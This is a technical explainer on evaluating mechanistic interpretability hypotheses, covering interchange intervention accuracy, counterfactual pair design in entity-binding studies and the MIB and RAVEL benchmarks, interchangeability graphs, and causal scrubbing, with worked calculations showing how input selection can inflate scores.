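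Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead rearranged the source. It lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and it asks what Ann loves. The base is unchanged and still asks about Tim. The possible answers after the swap are now all different:

- **Jam**, if the copied state holds a position. Ann is in the source's second group, and the base's second group contains jam.
- **Ale**, if it holds the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the base.
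- **Pie**, if it holds a pointer to the source's answer, because pie also appears in the base.
- **Tea**, if the swap has no effect.

They copied the whole activation vector at the final token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They found this layer separately for each model by checking where a swap starts to carry over the source's finished answer. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the information needed for retrieval builds up at the final token in layers 16 to 18.

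With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour in the middle of the list. There, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, in proportions that depended on the question. In groups of three entities, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle.

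Some answers matched none of the predictions, and these clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to. The positional signal seems to blur in the middle of a long list, so it favours several neighbouring groups rather than one. Plain IIA would have counted these answers as failures of the positional explanation, just like an answer from the far end of the list. Recording the model's answers shows that the explanation was roughly right about the location.

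The researchers also varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 in two models. As the list grew, the positional mechanism became less effective for groups in the middle. Longer lists also make the text longer, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all the texts were the same length. The trend remained, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

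In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used input pairs for which the positional mechanism gives the same answer as the reflexive mechanism on some questions and the lexical mechanism on others. The model consistently gave that shared answer. A test built only from these uninformative pairs would have given the purely positional explanation an excellent score, even with 20 groups.

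The abstract refers to nine models and ten binding tasks, but the study tested only 34 of the 90 possible combinations. It tested all nine models, which come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and have 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and the other about musicians and their instruments. It tested only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. The pattern was consistent across the combinations tested.

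### Is it a pointer or the answer?

If the model answers "pie" after the swap, the rearranged pair still leaves open whether the copied state might hold a pointer to pie or the finished answer. Both explanations predict the same word on every pair of this kind.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by making pairs in which the source's answer doesn't appear in the base. In their example, the base has the same four groups as before but asks what Ann loves. The source asks the same question but lists Ann with cod. A copied answer should make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer to cod has no target in the base.

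Copying the state at the usual layer did not make Gemma-2-2B give the source's answer. This supports the pointer explanation, unless the model has a mechanism that stops it from naming things the text doesn't mention. A second swap tested for this one layer later, after retrieval, and the model did give the source's answer. That rules out a suppressing mechanism in the layers that follow. The layer between the two swaps could still contain one, since only the state copied in the earlier swap passes through it.

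A further experiment makes that possibility less likely. The researchers returned to cases where the source's answer does appear in the base and blocked the final token's attention to it. The model again failed to give that answer, as we would expect if it had to look it up in the text.

The cod example also has a drawback. Because the base now asks about Ann, the lexical mechanism predicts "ale", which the model also outputs if the swap does nothing. The pair separates a pointer from an answer but no longer separates the lexical mechanism from an ineffective swap. A pair can only discriminate among a particular set of rivals, and changing it to rule out one may stop it from ruling out another.

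### What the combined model's 95 per cent measures

Since no single mechanism was enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three into one high-level model. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

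The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional group, and its width depends on that group's place in the list. Each of the other terms raises the score of a single group. The researchers learned the weights and the width from swaps on Gemma-2-2B in the music task. They ran 150 swaps for each combination of the three groups, averaged the resulting probabilities and held back 30 per cent of the 8,000 averages for validation and testing.

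The 95 per cent agreement reported in the abstract for the combined model is a mean Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.95, not the share of answers it predicted correctly. A similarity of 1 means that two probability distributions are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap. The purely positional model scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely. The averaging makes the task easier, because the combined model only has to match typical behaviour, not the result of each swap.

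The results of removing one mechanism at a time fit the earlier pattern. Without the lexical term, similarity hardly changed when the answer came first in its group (0.94) but fell to 0.75 when the answer came last. Without the reflexive term, similarity fell to 0.69 when the answer came first and stayed at 0.92 when it came last. The full model scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a second task and with Qwen2.5-7B.

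The results also held when the researchers varied the wording of each group or put smaller amounts of unrelated text between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional information nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened. So the balance between the mechanisms depends partly on the texts.

### Counterfactual datasets in MIB

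Designing pairs by hand for every study makes results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for interpretability methods that fixes the pairs in advance. In one part, a method has to find where a network holds a given high-level variable. Each base comes with sources that change particular features of it, and the test excludes examples where the network gets the base or a source wrong. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the cases that matter.

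In one question from the benchmark's multiple-choice task, salmon meat is pink and the options are A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for pink. The high-level model first finds the position of the right option, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. The benchmark tests the position and the letter as separate variables, using source inputs that move the right option, change the letters, or do both.

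| Change in the source | Answer if the site holds the position | Answer if it holds the letter | Answer if the swap does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | D |
| Letters become E, Z, F, L | D | L | D |
| Both | C | F | D |

If the source input differs from the base only in where the correct option appears, the test can't tell whether a site holds the option's position or its letter. Changing only the letters distinguishes these two explanations, but a site that holds the position then gives the same answer as a site that does nothing. Only changing both the position and the letters produces a different answer for each of the three possibilities.

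The main results average over all three kinds of source. If each kind counts equally, a site that holds only the finished letter scores a third for position, because it passes whenever the source only moves the option. An inert site also scores a third, because it passes whenever the source only changes the letters. Scores for position should therefore be compared with 33 per cent rather than zero. Copying Gemma-2's entire hidden vector scored 44 per cent for position on average across layers, and DAS scored 77.

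These pairs can't reveal a site that holds the right colour, because that colour is pink in the base and in all three sources, so swapping the site's contents would have no visible effect. To detect such a site, a researcher would need a source whose right answer is a colour listed under another letter in the base, such as white. The pairs also can't distinguish between explanations of how the network decides which option is right, because the high-level model treats that step as a lookup table. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well one variable fits, not whether the whole high-level model is correct.

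For the indirect object task, the benchmark separates the giver's name from the giver's position. Suppose the base mentions Nick and then John, with Nick as the giver. Reversing the order of the names changes only the giver's position. Making John the giver changes both variables, since John is mentioned second. Reversing the order and also making John the giver changes only the name, because the giver is still mentioned first. The two changes that affect a single variable do the most to separate the hypotheses. When both variables change, swapping either one should shift the prediction towards Nick, and the two hypotheses differ only in the size of the predicted shift.

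Another dataset, RAVEL, has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language. Suppose the base is a question about which continent Paris is on and the source is about Tokyo. Copying the country variable should leave the answer as Europe, but copying everything about Tokyo would change it to Asia. Half the bases are about the variable being tested, so the answer should change, and half are about another variable, so it should stay the same. Copying a site that holds everything about the city would give the right answer for roughly the first half, and copying one that has no effect would do so for roughly the second. Copying the entire hidden vector scored between 45 and 53 per cent on average, about what we would expect from either kind of site.

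Minimal pairs can mislead in the addition task, even though its benchmark was designed to prevent this. The variable under test is the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 17 + 22, which differs by one digit. Replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32, but the network would also output 32 if the site held the tens digit of the answer. Using 30 + 47 as the source separates these explanations. The network would then output 32 if the site held the carry, 72 if it held the tens digit, and 77 if it held the whole answer.

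Half of the benchmark's addition pairs are random, and half are minimal pairs that flip the carry while changing little else. In one minimal pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. (The main text describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example flips it.) Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the answer from 92 to 82. The source's tens digit is 8 and its whole answer is 82, so all three hypotheses predict the same output.

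On the minimal pairs, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to hold the carry at the last token in its middle layers. Mueller and colleagues concluded that this was probably the tens digit, which these pairs can't distinguish from the carry. On random pairs, they report "total failure".

The published scores combine the two halves of the test, minimal pairs and random pairs. DAS reached 54 per cent on average across Llama's layers and 65 per cent at the best layer, which Mueller and colleagues call faint signs of success. A site that held only the final answer would pass on every minimal pair and hardly any random ones, so it would score about 50 per cent without representing a carry.

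The released data also include pairs that differ only in a tens digit, such as 27 + 64 with 47 + 64. The carry is 1 in both, so copying it should leave the answer at 91, whereas copying the finished answer would give 111. A site that holds the carry passes on both these pairs and the pairs that flip the carry. An inert site passes only on these pairs, and a site that holds the finished answer passes only on the pairs that flip the carry.

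## How does the make-up of the input set change the score?

IIA is an average, so it depends on how many pairs of each kind the researcher runs. If a share $w_k$ of the pairs belongs to kind $k$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{IIA}_k$$

The scores $\mathrm{IIA}_k$ depend on the network, the explanation and the alignment, but the weights depend on the researcher's choice of inputs.

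An average can also hide that an effect occurs in only part of the data. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal LessWrong post, gives an example from the indirect object task. It concerns a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Intervening on the feature had a clear average effect over all the prompts, so it seemed important for the task, but its activations showed that it was involved only in prompts where the giver is the person named first. The post reports the same problem with steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to encourage some behaviour. The average effect grew smoothly with the steering strength, while a significant fraction of the examples moved the opposite way.

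These experiments measured effect size, not IIA, but both scores are averages. If an intervention changes a score by 2 on half the prompts and by 0 on the other half, the average change is 1, which describes neither half. The author suggests reporting the variance alongside the average. With IIA, the variance adds no information, because each swap either passes or fails, so an IIA of $p$ always has a variance of $p(1-p)$. To learn more, we have to look at which pairs fail.

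### The interchangeability graph

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a method for finding the inputs on which an explanation works. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS. The method is most useful when the IIA is above chance but well short of perfect.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, and join two inputs if the swap passes in both directions. Then look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined.
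4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They call this the interchangeability graph. It resembles the graph Pîslar and colleagues drew for the addition task, but a pair that passes in only one direction gets no line.

No efficient method is known for finding the largest group in such a graph, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. They run it ten times, starting each time from a different one of the ten inputs with the most connections. Each step adds the input that keeps the highest share of pairs in the group connected, and the run stops when any addition would take that share below 98 per cent. The largest of the ten results becomes a group, and the search is repeated on the remaining inputs.

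Their main example is a logic task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six tokens and say whether a formula about them is true. The formula has three parts: $o_1$ is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, $o_2$ if the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ if the second and fourth match. The right answer is

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

and we can write $o_4$ for "$o_1$ and $o_2$". The network was right 99.7 per cent of the time.

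Li and colleagues deliberately started with too crude an explanation, in which $o_5$ was the only variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the final position and a weaker one, with an IIA of about 0.78, at an earlier site in layer 7. The graph for the earlier site split into two groups, one with $o_4$ false and the other with $o_4$ true. Swaps mostly passed within each group and often failed between them. When $o_4$ is false, the answer is $o_3$, so a site that holds only $o_3$ looks as if it holds the whole answer. They concluded that they should split $o_5$ into $o_4$ and $o_3$.

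### From 81 to 95 per cent without changing the network

An idealised version of this task shows how much the mix of inputs matters. Suppose the site carries exactly $o_3$, and $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are independent and each true half the time. After a swap, the network combines the base's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$, while the counterfactual label is the source's $o_5$. If the source's $o_3$ is true, the output and the label are both true, so the swap passes. If it is false, the output is the base's $o_4$ and the label is the source's $o_4$. A swap therefore fails only when the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ in $o_4$.

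Since $o_4$ is true for a quarter of the inputs, two random inputs differ in it with probability $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$. Half of those pairs have a source with $o_3$ false, so

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac38 = \tfrac{13}{16} \approx 81\%$$

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Base and source have the same $o_4$ | 62.5% | 100% |
| Base and source differ in $o_4$ | 37.5% | 50% |

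This is close to the 78 per cent that Li and colleagues measured, so a site that carries little besides $o_3$ would account for most of their result.

Now let $o_4$ be false on a share $q$ of the inputs, and leave everything else alone. The same reasoning gives

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.95$, the score is about 95 per cent, although the site still carries only $o_3$ and the explanation is as wrong as before. Swaps between the groups still fail half the time, but they now make up less than a tenth of the test. By choosing $q$, a researcher could obtain any score from 75 per cent up to 100.

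That doesn't require intent to mislead. If the researcher had drawn the six tokens at random from a small vocabulary, without balancing the three parts of the formula, the vocabulary's size would have determined $q$. Someone who got 95 per cent would probably attribute the remaining failures to noise, whereas Li and colleagues looked further because they got 78 per cent.

### When the swap has nothing to change

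In the idealised task, the site that carries $o_3$ scores 100 per cent both when $o_4$ is true and when it is false, but only the second score is evidence about the site. When $o_4$ is true, the answer is true whatever $o_3$ is, so the swap should never change the answer and an inert site would also score 100 per cent. When $o_4$ is false, the swap should change the answer in half the pairs, so an inert site would score 50 per cent.

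An inert site passes whenever base and source agree on the variable under test, so it always produces a perfect group for each value of that variable. In the idealised task, $o_5$ is true for 62.5 per cent of inputs, so an inert site would give a perfect group of that size. The largest group for a site that carries $o_3$ is not much bigger, at 75 per cent. The size of a group is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how many of its pairs required a change.

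This affects the next step in the logic study, where Li and colleagues aligned $o_4$ with a site in layer 5 and again found two groups with high scores. In the main group, $o_1$ was always false, so $o_4$ was always false too, and no swap inside the group should change anything. The group's high score shows that swapping does no damage, but it gives little evidence about what the site holds. Any informative swaps must be in the other group or between the two.

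Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses the intended formula and not "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which always gives the same answer as the intended one. The rival formula never computes $o_4$, so the best evidence for their conclusion is a nearly perfect alignment for $o_4$, found at another site over all the correctly answered inputs.

The problem was known from the start. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used an early form of the graph to study Google's language model BERT. BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "pug" and "dog". The high-level variable records which of the two words is more general, and "not" reverses the answer. They ran about seven million swaps at one site and found groups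 of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap passed.

In one study, each group had to contain both values of the variable, because with only one value no swap would change the output, and there would be no guarantee that the site played any role. The search therefore favoured examples with several successful swaps that changed the answer.

They also asked how large a group could arise by chance. If each of the $n = 2{,}678$ examples were joined to each other one with probability one half, the expected number of groups of size $k$ would be

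$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-\binom{k}{2}}$$

which is below $10^{-8}$ for any $k$ above 20. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign.) This rules out a site that scrambles the output at random. It doesn't rule out an inert one, which would produce perfect groups of many hundreds, so the requirement that both values occur is doing essential work. Even so, the largest group covers less than 4 per cent of the data and includes only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset.

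### English-speaking cities in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of city attributes from the previous section, averages two scores. The "Cause" score is the share of prompts about the attribute under test that pass. The "Iso" score (for isolation) is the share of prompts about other attributes that pass, which requires the answer to stay the same.

An inert site averages about 50, so an average near 50 does not by itself indicate partial success. The sparse autoencoder that Huang and colleagues tested on Llama2-7B scored 5.0 and 91.8 for the language attribute on cities outside the training set. Its average of 48.4 comes almost entirely from the second score, which measures leaving answers unchanged.

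The score also depends on what is new in the test set. Huang and colleagues tested MDAS, a version of DAS that trains for both goals at once, on unseen entities (such as cities or people) with familiar prompts, and on familiar entities with unseen prompts. Its Cause score for a city's language was 51.7 per cent on unseen cities but 20.0 per cent on unseen prompts. For the country where a Nobel laureate was born, it was 28.0 per cent on unseen people and 72.8 per cent on unseen prompts. The combined score, averaged over the whole benchmark, differed much less, at 60.1 on unseen entities and 65.6 on unseen prompts.

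Li and colleagues applied MDAS to the language attribute in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Base and source used the same prompt and differed only in the city. The alignment's IIA on held-out data was 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs were joined. But the search found two dense groups, each with an IIA of around 98 per cent. One contained almost all English-speaking cities and the other almost all Spanish-speaking ones. The remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low score.

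The input pairs don't support Li and colleagues' description of the alignment as highly faithful for English and Spanish. If the base asks what language people in San Francisco speak and the source is about London, the label is "English", which the network would output even without the intervention. A site would therefore pass the test whether it holds the language, holds the whole city, or does nothing.

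Swaps between San Francisco and Madrid would be informative because the answer should change. If the site held the language of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, these swaps would pass in both directions and the two languages would belong in one group. The search put them in separate groups, which suggests that most of these swaps fail in at least one direction.

The low overall scores fit the same reading. For example, if 30 per cent of the cities spoke English, 15 per cent spoke Spanish, and each of the rest spoke a different language, an inert site would pass the test on about $0.30^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 11$ per cent of pairs, all of them pairs in which both cities share a language. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolates language only by "collapsing the target representation", and that it does not capture the attribute as a whole. That describes the failure fairly, but it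 leaves little reason to count the two languages as successes.

### Positions in a list

The entity-binding result holds up better. Li and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B lists of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked it who filled a particular container. They tested only the positional explanation, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found to work best at the ends of a list. They built a graph from 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and 24 per cent of the pairs of prompts were joined.

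The search recovered the known pattern without using position labels. The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero), and the other group of questions about positions 3 to 8. Unlike the language groups, the well-explained group contains several values of the variable. If its four positions are equally common, base and source share a position in a quarter of the pairs, so an inert site would score about 25 per cent.

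A classifier given only the position in question reproduced this division. For the inputs it assigned to the well-explained group, the IIA was 90 per cent, and 81 per cent of pairs were joined. For a second classifier, which used features from a sparse autoencoder, the figures were 98 and 97 per cent. The share of joined pairs is lower than the IIA because a pair is joined only if both directions pass. If each direction passes independently 90 per cent of the time, both pass $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81$ per cent of the time, which matches the first classifier's result.

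### Choosing inputs after seeing the results

The high scores inside the groups are partly a product of the method. The search accepts a group only if at least 98 per cent of its pairs pass in both directions, so the IIA on those pairs cannot be below 98 per cent. It also keeps adding inputs while the threshold allows, which pushes the scores of large groups down towards 98 per cent. The scores of "around 98 per cent" for English and Spanish therefore reflect where the search stopped. The informative results are how large the groups are, what their members have in common and whether swaps inside them should change the output.

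Requiring a group to contain more than one value can also fail as a safeguard when the test allows a small tolerance. A group of 99 English-speaking cities and one Spanish-speaking city has 4,950 pairs, of which 99, or exactly 2 per cent, involve the Spanish-speaking city. The group can therefore meet the 98 per cent threshold even if all 99 of those swaps fail. A researcher who required both languages to appear would then accept the group, although no swap that should have changed the answer did so. Scoring those pairs separately prevents this.

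In the comments under the LessWrong post, its author considers removing inputs to make the variance as small as possible, but warns that this is hard to do without it looking like p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result). The same objection applies when a researcher picks a group of inputs because its swaps passed. Those swaps can't also independently test the claim that the explanation works on these inputs.

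This objection does not rule out using the groups for diagnosis. In the logic task, the groups led Li and colleagues to a better hypothesis, which they could then test in the normal way. The problem arises only when someone presents the score within a group as though the group had been fixed beforehand.

The classifier partly addresses the worry that the groups are an accident of one finite graph. If its predictions hold for unseen inputs, the groups reflect something systematic. In the binding task, the position rule is also simple enough for another researcher to apply to new prompts and test with fresh swaps. But predicting group membership accurately doesn't show that the explanation works. The RAVEL classifier predicted the groups with 90 per cent accuracy, which is unsurprising because a city's language is a real property and the network's activations contain information about it. Even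 if the classifier were perfect, the swaps would still have nothing to change within those groups.

The logic task has a different limitation. One of its two classifiers received the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ as inputs, so the researchers had already named the distinction it was meant to find. The other used sparse autoencoder features and mostly agreed with the first, but someone still had to recognise what separated the groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the researcher to supply the task and a candidate explanation.

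### Keeping only the correct answers

Discarding inputs that the network answers wrongly is a milder kind of selection, because the researcher does it before running any swaps. Huang and colleagues argue that it lets them focus on why networks succeed, and that it avoids a complication, since methods are biased in different ways when the network is wrong. For Llama2-7B, they kept the 800 of 3,552 cities and the 90 of 150 prompt templates on which the network was most accurate, and its average accuracy on these was 97.1 per cent. The results therefore cover only the cities on which the network does best, less than a quarter of the original list.

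Filtering out the prompts a network gets wrong narrows the claim, and it can also make a test misleading. Suppose a network in the indirect object task always outputs the first name in the sentence, so it is right only when the recipient comes first. If we discard the prompts it gets wrong, the recipient comes first in every remaining prompt, as in the badly designed template from the second section, even though the original prompts were balanced. A site that stores the first name will then pass every test for storing the recipient.

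The share of discarded inputs gives a rough idea of the danger. In this example it is half. The network got only 0.3 per cent of inputs wrong in the logic task and less than 2 per cent in the binding task, so the filter can't have changed the mix much in either. The share for the months questions from the first section lies in between, but the discarded questions all ran past December.

### Combining explanations that each cover some inputs

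When an explanation fails on some inputs, we can also give those inputs a different explanation. Pîslar and colleagues do this with combined causal models, which divide the inputs into groups and assign each group its own high-level model. In one illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. They assign the trivial model from the previous section to inputs that no other model can explain.

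Assigning inputs to different causal models separates two quantities that a single score combines. Faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. For each required IIA, a greedy search finds the largest set of inputs that any one model can cover, removes those inputs, and looks for another model to cover the rest.

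In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was 0.9 or higher, and the combination of all the models covered the most. At 0.8, combining them made no difference.

Their 64-input logic task asks for the truth value of a formula that joins two statements, X and Y, with "and" or "or". X, Y and the whole formula can each be negated. When the researchers required a perfect score, the models for X, for its optional negation and for the result of applying that negation to X each covered half the inputs or fewer. Combining either of the first two models with the third raised coverage to 75 per cent. Another combination covered 88 per cent, although each of its parts covered less than half.

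The rise from 50 to 75 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two inert sites would produce it too. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and an inert site passes on every pair among them. Of the other 32 inputs, X with its optional negation applied is true in 16, and a second inert site passes on every pair among those. The two sites therefore score perfectly on 48 inputs, or 75 per cent, without any swap changing either variable.

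The real sites were not inert, because every model reached an IIA of at least 0.8 over all 64 inputs, and an inert site for X would have scored about 0.75. The 88 per cent coverage is also evidence of this, since two inert sites could not cover that much, but the 75 per cent coverage is not.

Combined models are also easier to satisfy because the search scores each model only on pairs within its own group. If the search splits the 1,000 addition problems into two groups of 500, it never scores the 500,000 ordered pairs that take one problem from each group, which are slightly more than half of all pairs. In the idealised logic task, all the failures are in pairs that cross between groups.

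## What does causal scrubbing resample from, and what can it miss?

Causal scrubbing automates most of the choice of input pairs that researchers make themselves in interchange interventions. The researcher supplies a hypothesis and a dataset, and an algorithm works out which swaps should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right. It then makes as many of those swaps as it can in a single run. The choice of dataset still matters because every replacement value comes from an input in it.

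*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method. Redwood wanted researchers to be able to measure how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour with a single number, without designing a new experiment each time.

### From a hypothesis to a score

A hypothesis consists of a computational graph of the network, a computational graph of the high-level model, and an alignment between their nodes. Every connection in the high-level model must also exist in the network. Any part of the network without a high-level counterpart counts as unimportant.

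This alignment pairs nodes but, unlike the ones in the first section, doesn't translate activations into high-level values. The algorithm therefore tests a weaker claim, that two inputs with the same high-level value are interchangeable at the matching node.

In Redwood Research's example, an input is three numbers with a true-or-false label. Node A is supposed to check whether the first number is greater than 3, and B whether the second is. D checks whether either condition holds, and a further node, C, is supposed to be irrelevant. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

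1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label.
2. The output depends on D, which is true for the reference. Draw another input for which D is true, say (2, 9, 1).
3. D depends on A and B. For (2, 9, 1), A is false and B is true. Draw one input that makes A false, say (1, 8, 8), and another that makes B true, say (7, 5, 0). For C, any input will do.
4. A should depend only on the first number. Give it a 1 in first place, and take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way.
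5. Run the network's own computations forward from these pieces, and compare the result with the label of (5, 6, 7).

The network never runs on the reference itself, but its answer should still be as good as usual if the hypothesis is right. The algorithm repeats this for many references and averages the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are.

All the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input. Drawing a separate input for each would be a stricter test, and its result would depend on how finely the researcher divided the network. The algorithm can also require a lot of compute, because it visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

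*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proves that each input that causal scrubbing draws is, on its own, an ordinary random draw from the dataset. It also proves that the inputs are jointly as random as they can be while every node in the high-level model still receives its usual combinations of values.

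The score compares three average losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{random}}}\times 100\%$$

$E_{\text{model}}$ is the network's ordinary loss, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $E_{\text{random}}$ is its loss on labels shuffled so they no longer match its answers. A perfect hypothesis scores 100 per cent, and one that captures nothing should score about zero. The score can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

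### Swaps that should change nothing

The addition network again has a subspace that is supposed to hold X + Y. An interchange intervention on the base (4, 2, 8) can use any source, and with (2, 9, 7) the answer should change from 14 to 19. Causal scrubbing uses only sources whose first two numbers also sum to 6, such as (1, 5, 3). Of the 1,000 inputs, 50 qualify, and after the swap the answer should still be 14.

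An inert subspace would pass all of these swaps, so causal scrubbing also replaces everything the hypothesis leaves out. If the network actually stores X + Y somewhere else, the algorithm overwrites that location with the values it takes on a random input, and the network's answer goes wrong.

This protection is incomplete. A hypothesis can correctly identify the part of the network that matters and also assign a made-up role to an inert part. The false claim doesn't lower the score, because no replacement value in the inert part can change the output. A vague hypothesis can also score well. If every node is supposed to carry the complete input, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so the algorithm makes no swaps and the score is 100 per cent.

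One reader asked whether causal scrubbing could also make swaps that should change the network's behaviour, and check that they do. A member of the team replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could take the network far from the states it normally reaches. A correct explanation might then fail the test.

Causal scrubbing accepts fewer sources than other methods, but it makes many more replacements in each run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, says that it performs fewer interventions, which is true only of the sources it accepts.

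Causal scrubbing can also replace a node's value differently for each node that uses it. Suppose the output depends directly on both B and C, and C also depends on B. Causal scrubbing can compute the output using B's value from one input, and compute C using B's value from another. A plain interchange intervention can't do this, although the recursive kind described in the first section can. So each method can accept hypotheses that the other would reject.

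### How the dataset fixes the test

Suppose a network's output is a yes-or-no feature $a$, carried by a single node, but the hypothesis is that the node carries a different feature $b$. Each feature is true for half the dataset, and they agree on a share $p$ of the inputs. Causal scrubbing replaces the node's value with its value on another input that has the same $b$. The output stays the same if $a$ and $b$ agree on both inputs or disagree on both, so the accuracy after scrubbing is

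$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Accuracy here is the share of runs in which the output matches the network's original answer. The last column gives the IIA for the same false hypothesis when any input can be a source.

| Agreement between $a$ and $b$ | Accuracy after scrubbing | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 50% (independent) | 50% | 50% |

The network and hypothesis are the same in every row, and only the dataset differs. When features $a$ and $b$ always agree, grouping the inputs by either one gives the same groups, so no swap the algorithm makes can expose the mistake. The puzzle about two equal inputs is an example. Redwood Research acknowledge this limit and note that a strong but imperfect correlation can also hide a mislabelled feature.

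At 95 per cent agreement, scrubbing gives the lower score because a mismatch can occur in either the reference or its replacement. The false hypothesis still recovers 81 per cent of the accuracy above chance, since $(90.5-50)/(100-50) = 0.81$.

Keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly would hide the mistake, as in the earlier indirect object example. If the correct answer is $b$, the features agree on all of those inputs, and the false hypothesis's score rises from 90.5 to 100 per cent.

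The formula also gives 100 per cent when $a$ and $b$ always disagree, because a node that holds the opposite of $b$ sorts the inputs into the same two groups, and causal scrubbing checks only the grouping. This matters less in practice, because knowing that a feature is false is as informative as knowing that it is true.

### When no other input shares the property

Some claimed properties are so specific that only one input in the dataset has them. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A collection of web pages probably contains only one such text, so the hypothesis can't be tested with that data.

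In the published procedure, the inputs eligible to replace a reference input include the reference itself. If no other input qualifies, the algorithm replaces the value with an identical one and the network performs as usual, so the score doesn't show that there were no other inputs to sample.

Small groups cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the claimed property has nothing to do with a balanced yes-or-no output, and each value of the property occurs in $m$ inputs. The algorithm draws the reference itself with probability $1/m$ and otherwise gets the answer right half the time by luck. On average, the accuracy is

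$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac12\left(1-\frac1m\right) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2m}$$

This is 100 per cent for groups of one, 75 per cent for groups of two and 55 per cent for groups of ten. A worthless hypothesis can therefore look good on a small dataset and fail on a larger one from the same source.

One remedy is to write or generate new inputs that have the property, rather than searching the dataset for them. Continuous quantities need a different remedy, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value and the algorithm doesn't allow swaps between inputs whose values are only close. Redwood Research experimented with a version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, but left several conceptual problems unsolved. It also points out an inconsistency in the original method, which requires exact agreement for a swap even though its users accept hypotheses with imperfect scores.

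### Why resample instead of deleting?

Researchers had usually tested whether part of a network matters by setting its activations to zero (zero ablation) or to their average over a dataset (mean ablation). Redwood Research argues that both test the wrong claim. When people say that a part doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input. Later layers may still depend on receiving values of the usual size and spread from it. Resampling ablation replaces the part's activations with those from another input, which keeps their usual size and spread but removes the information about the current input.

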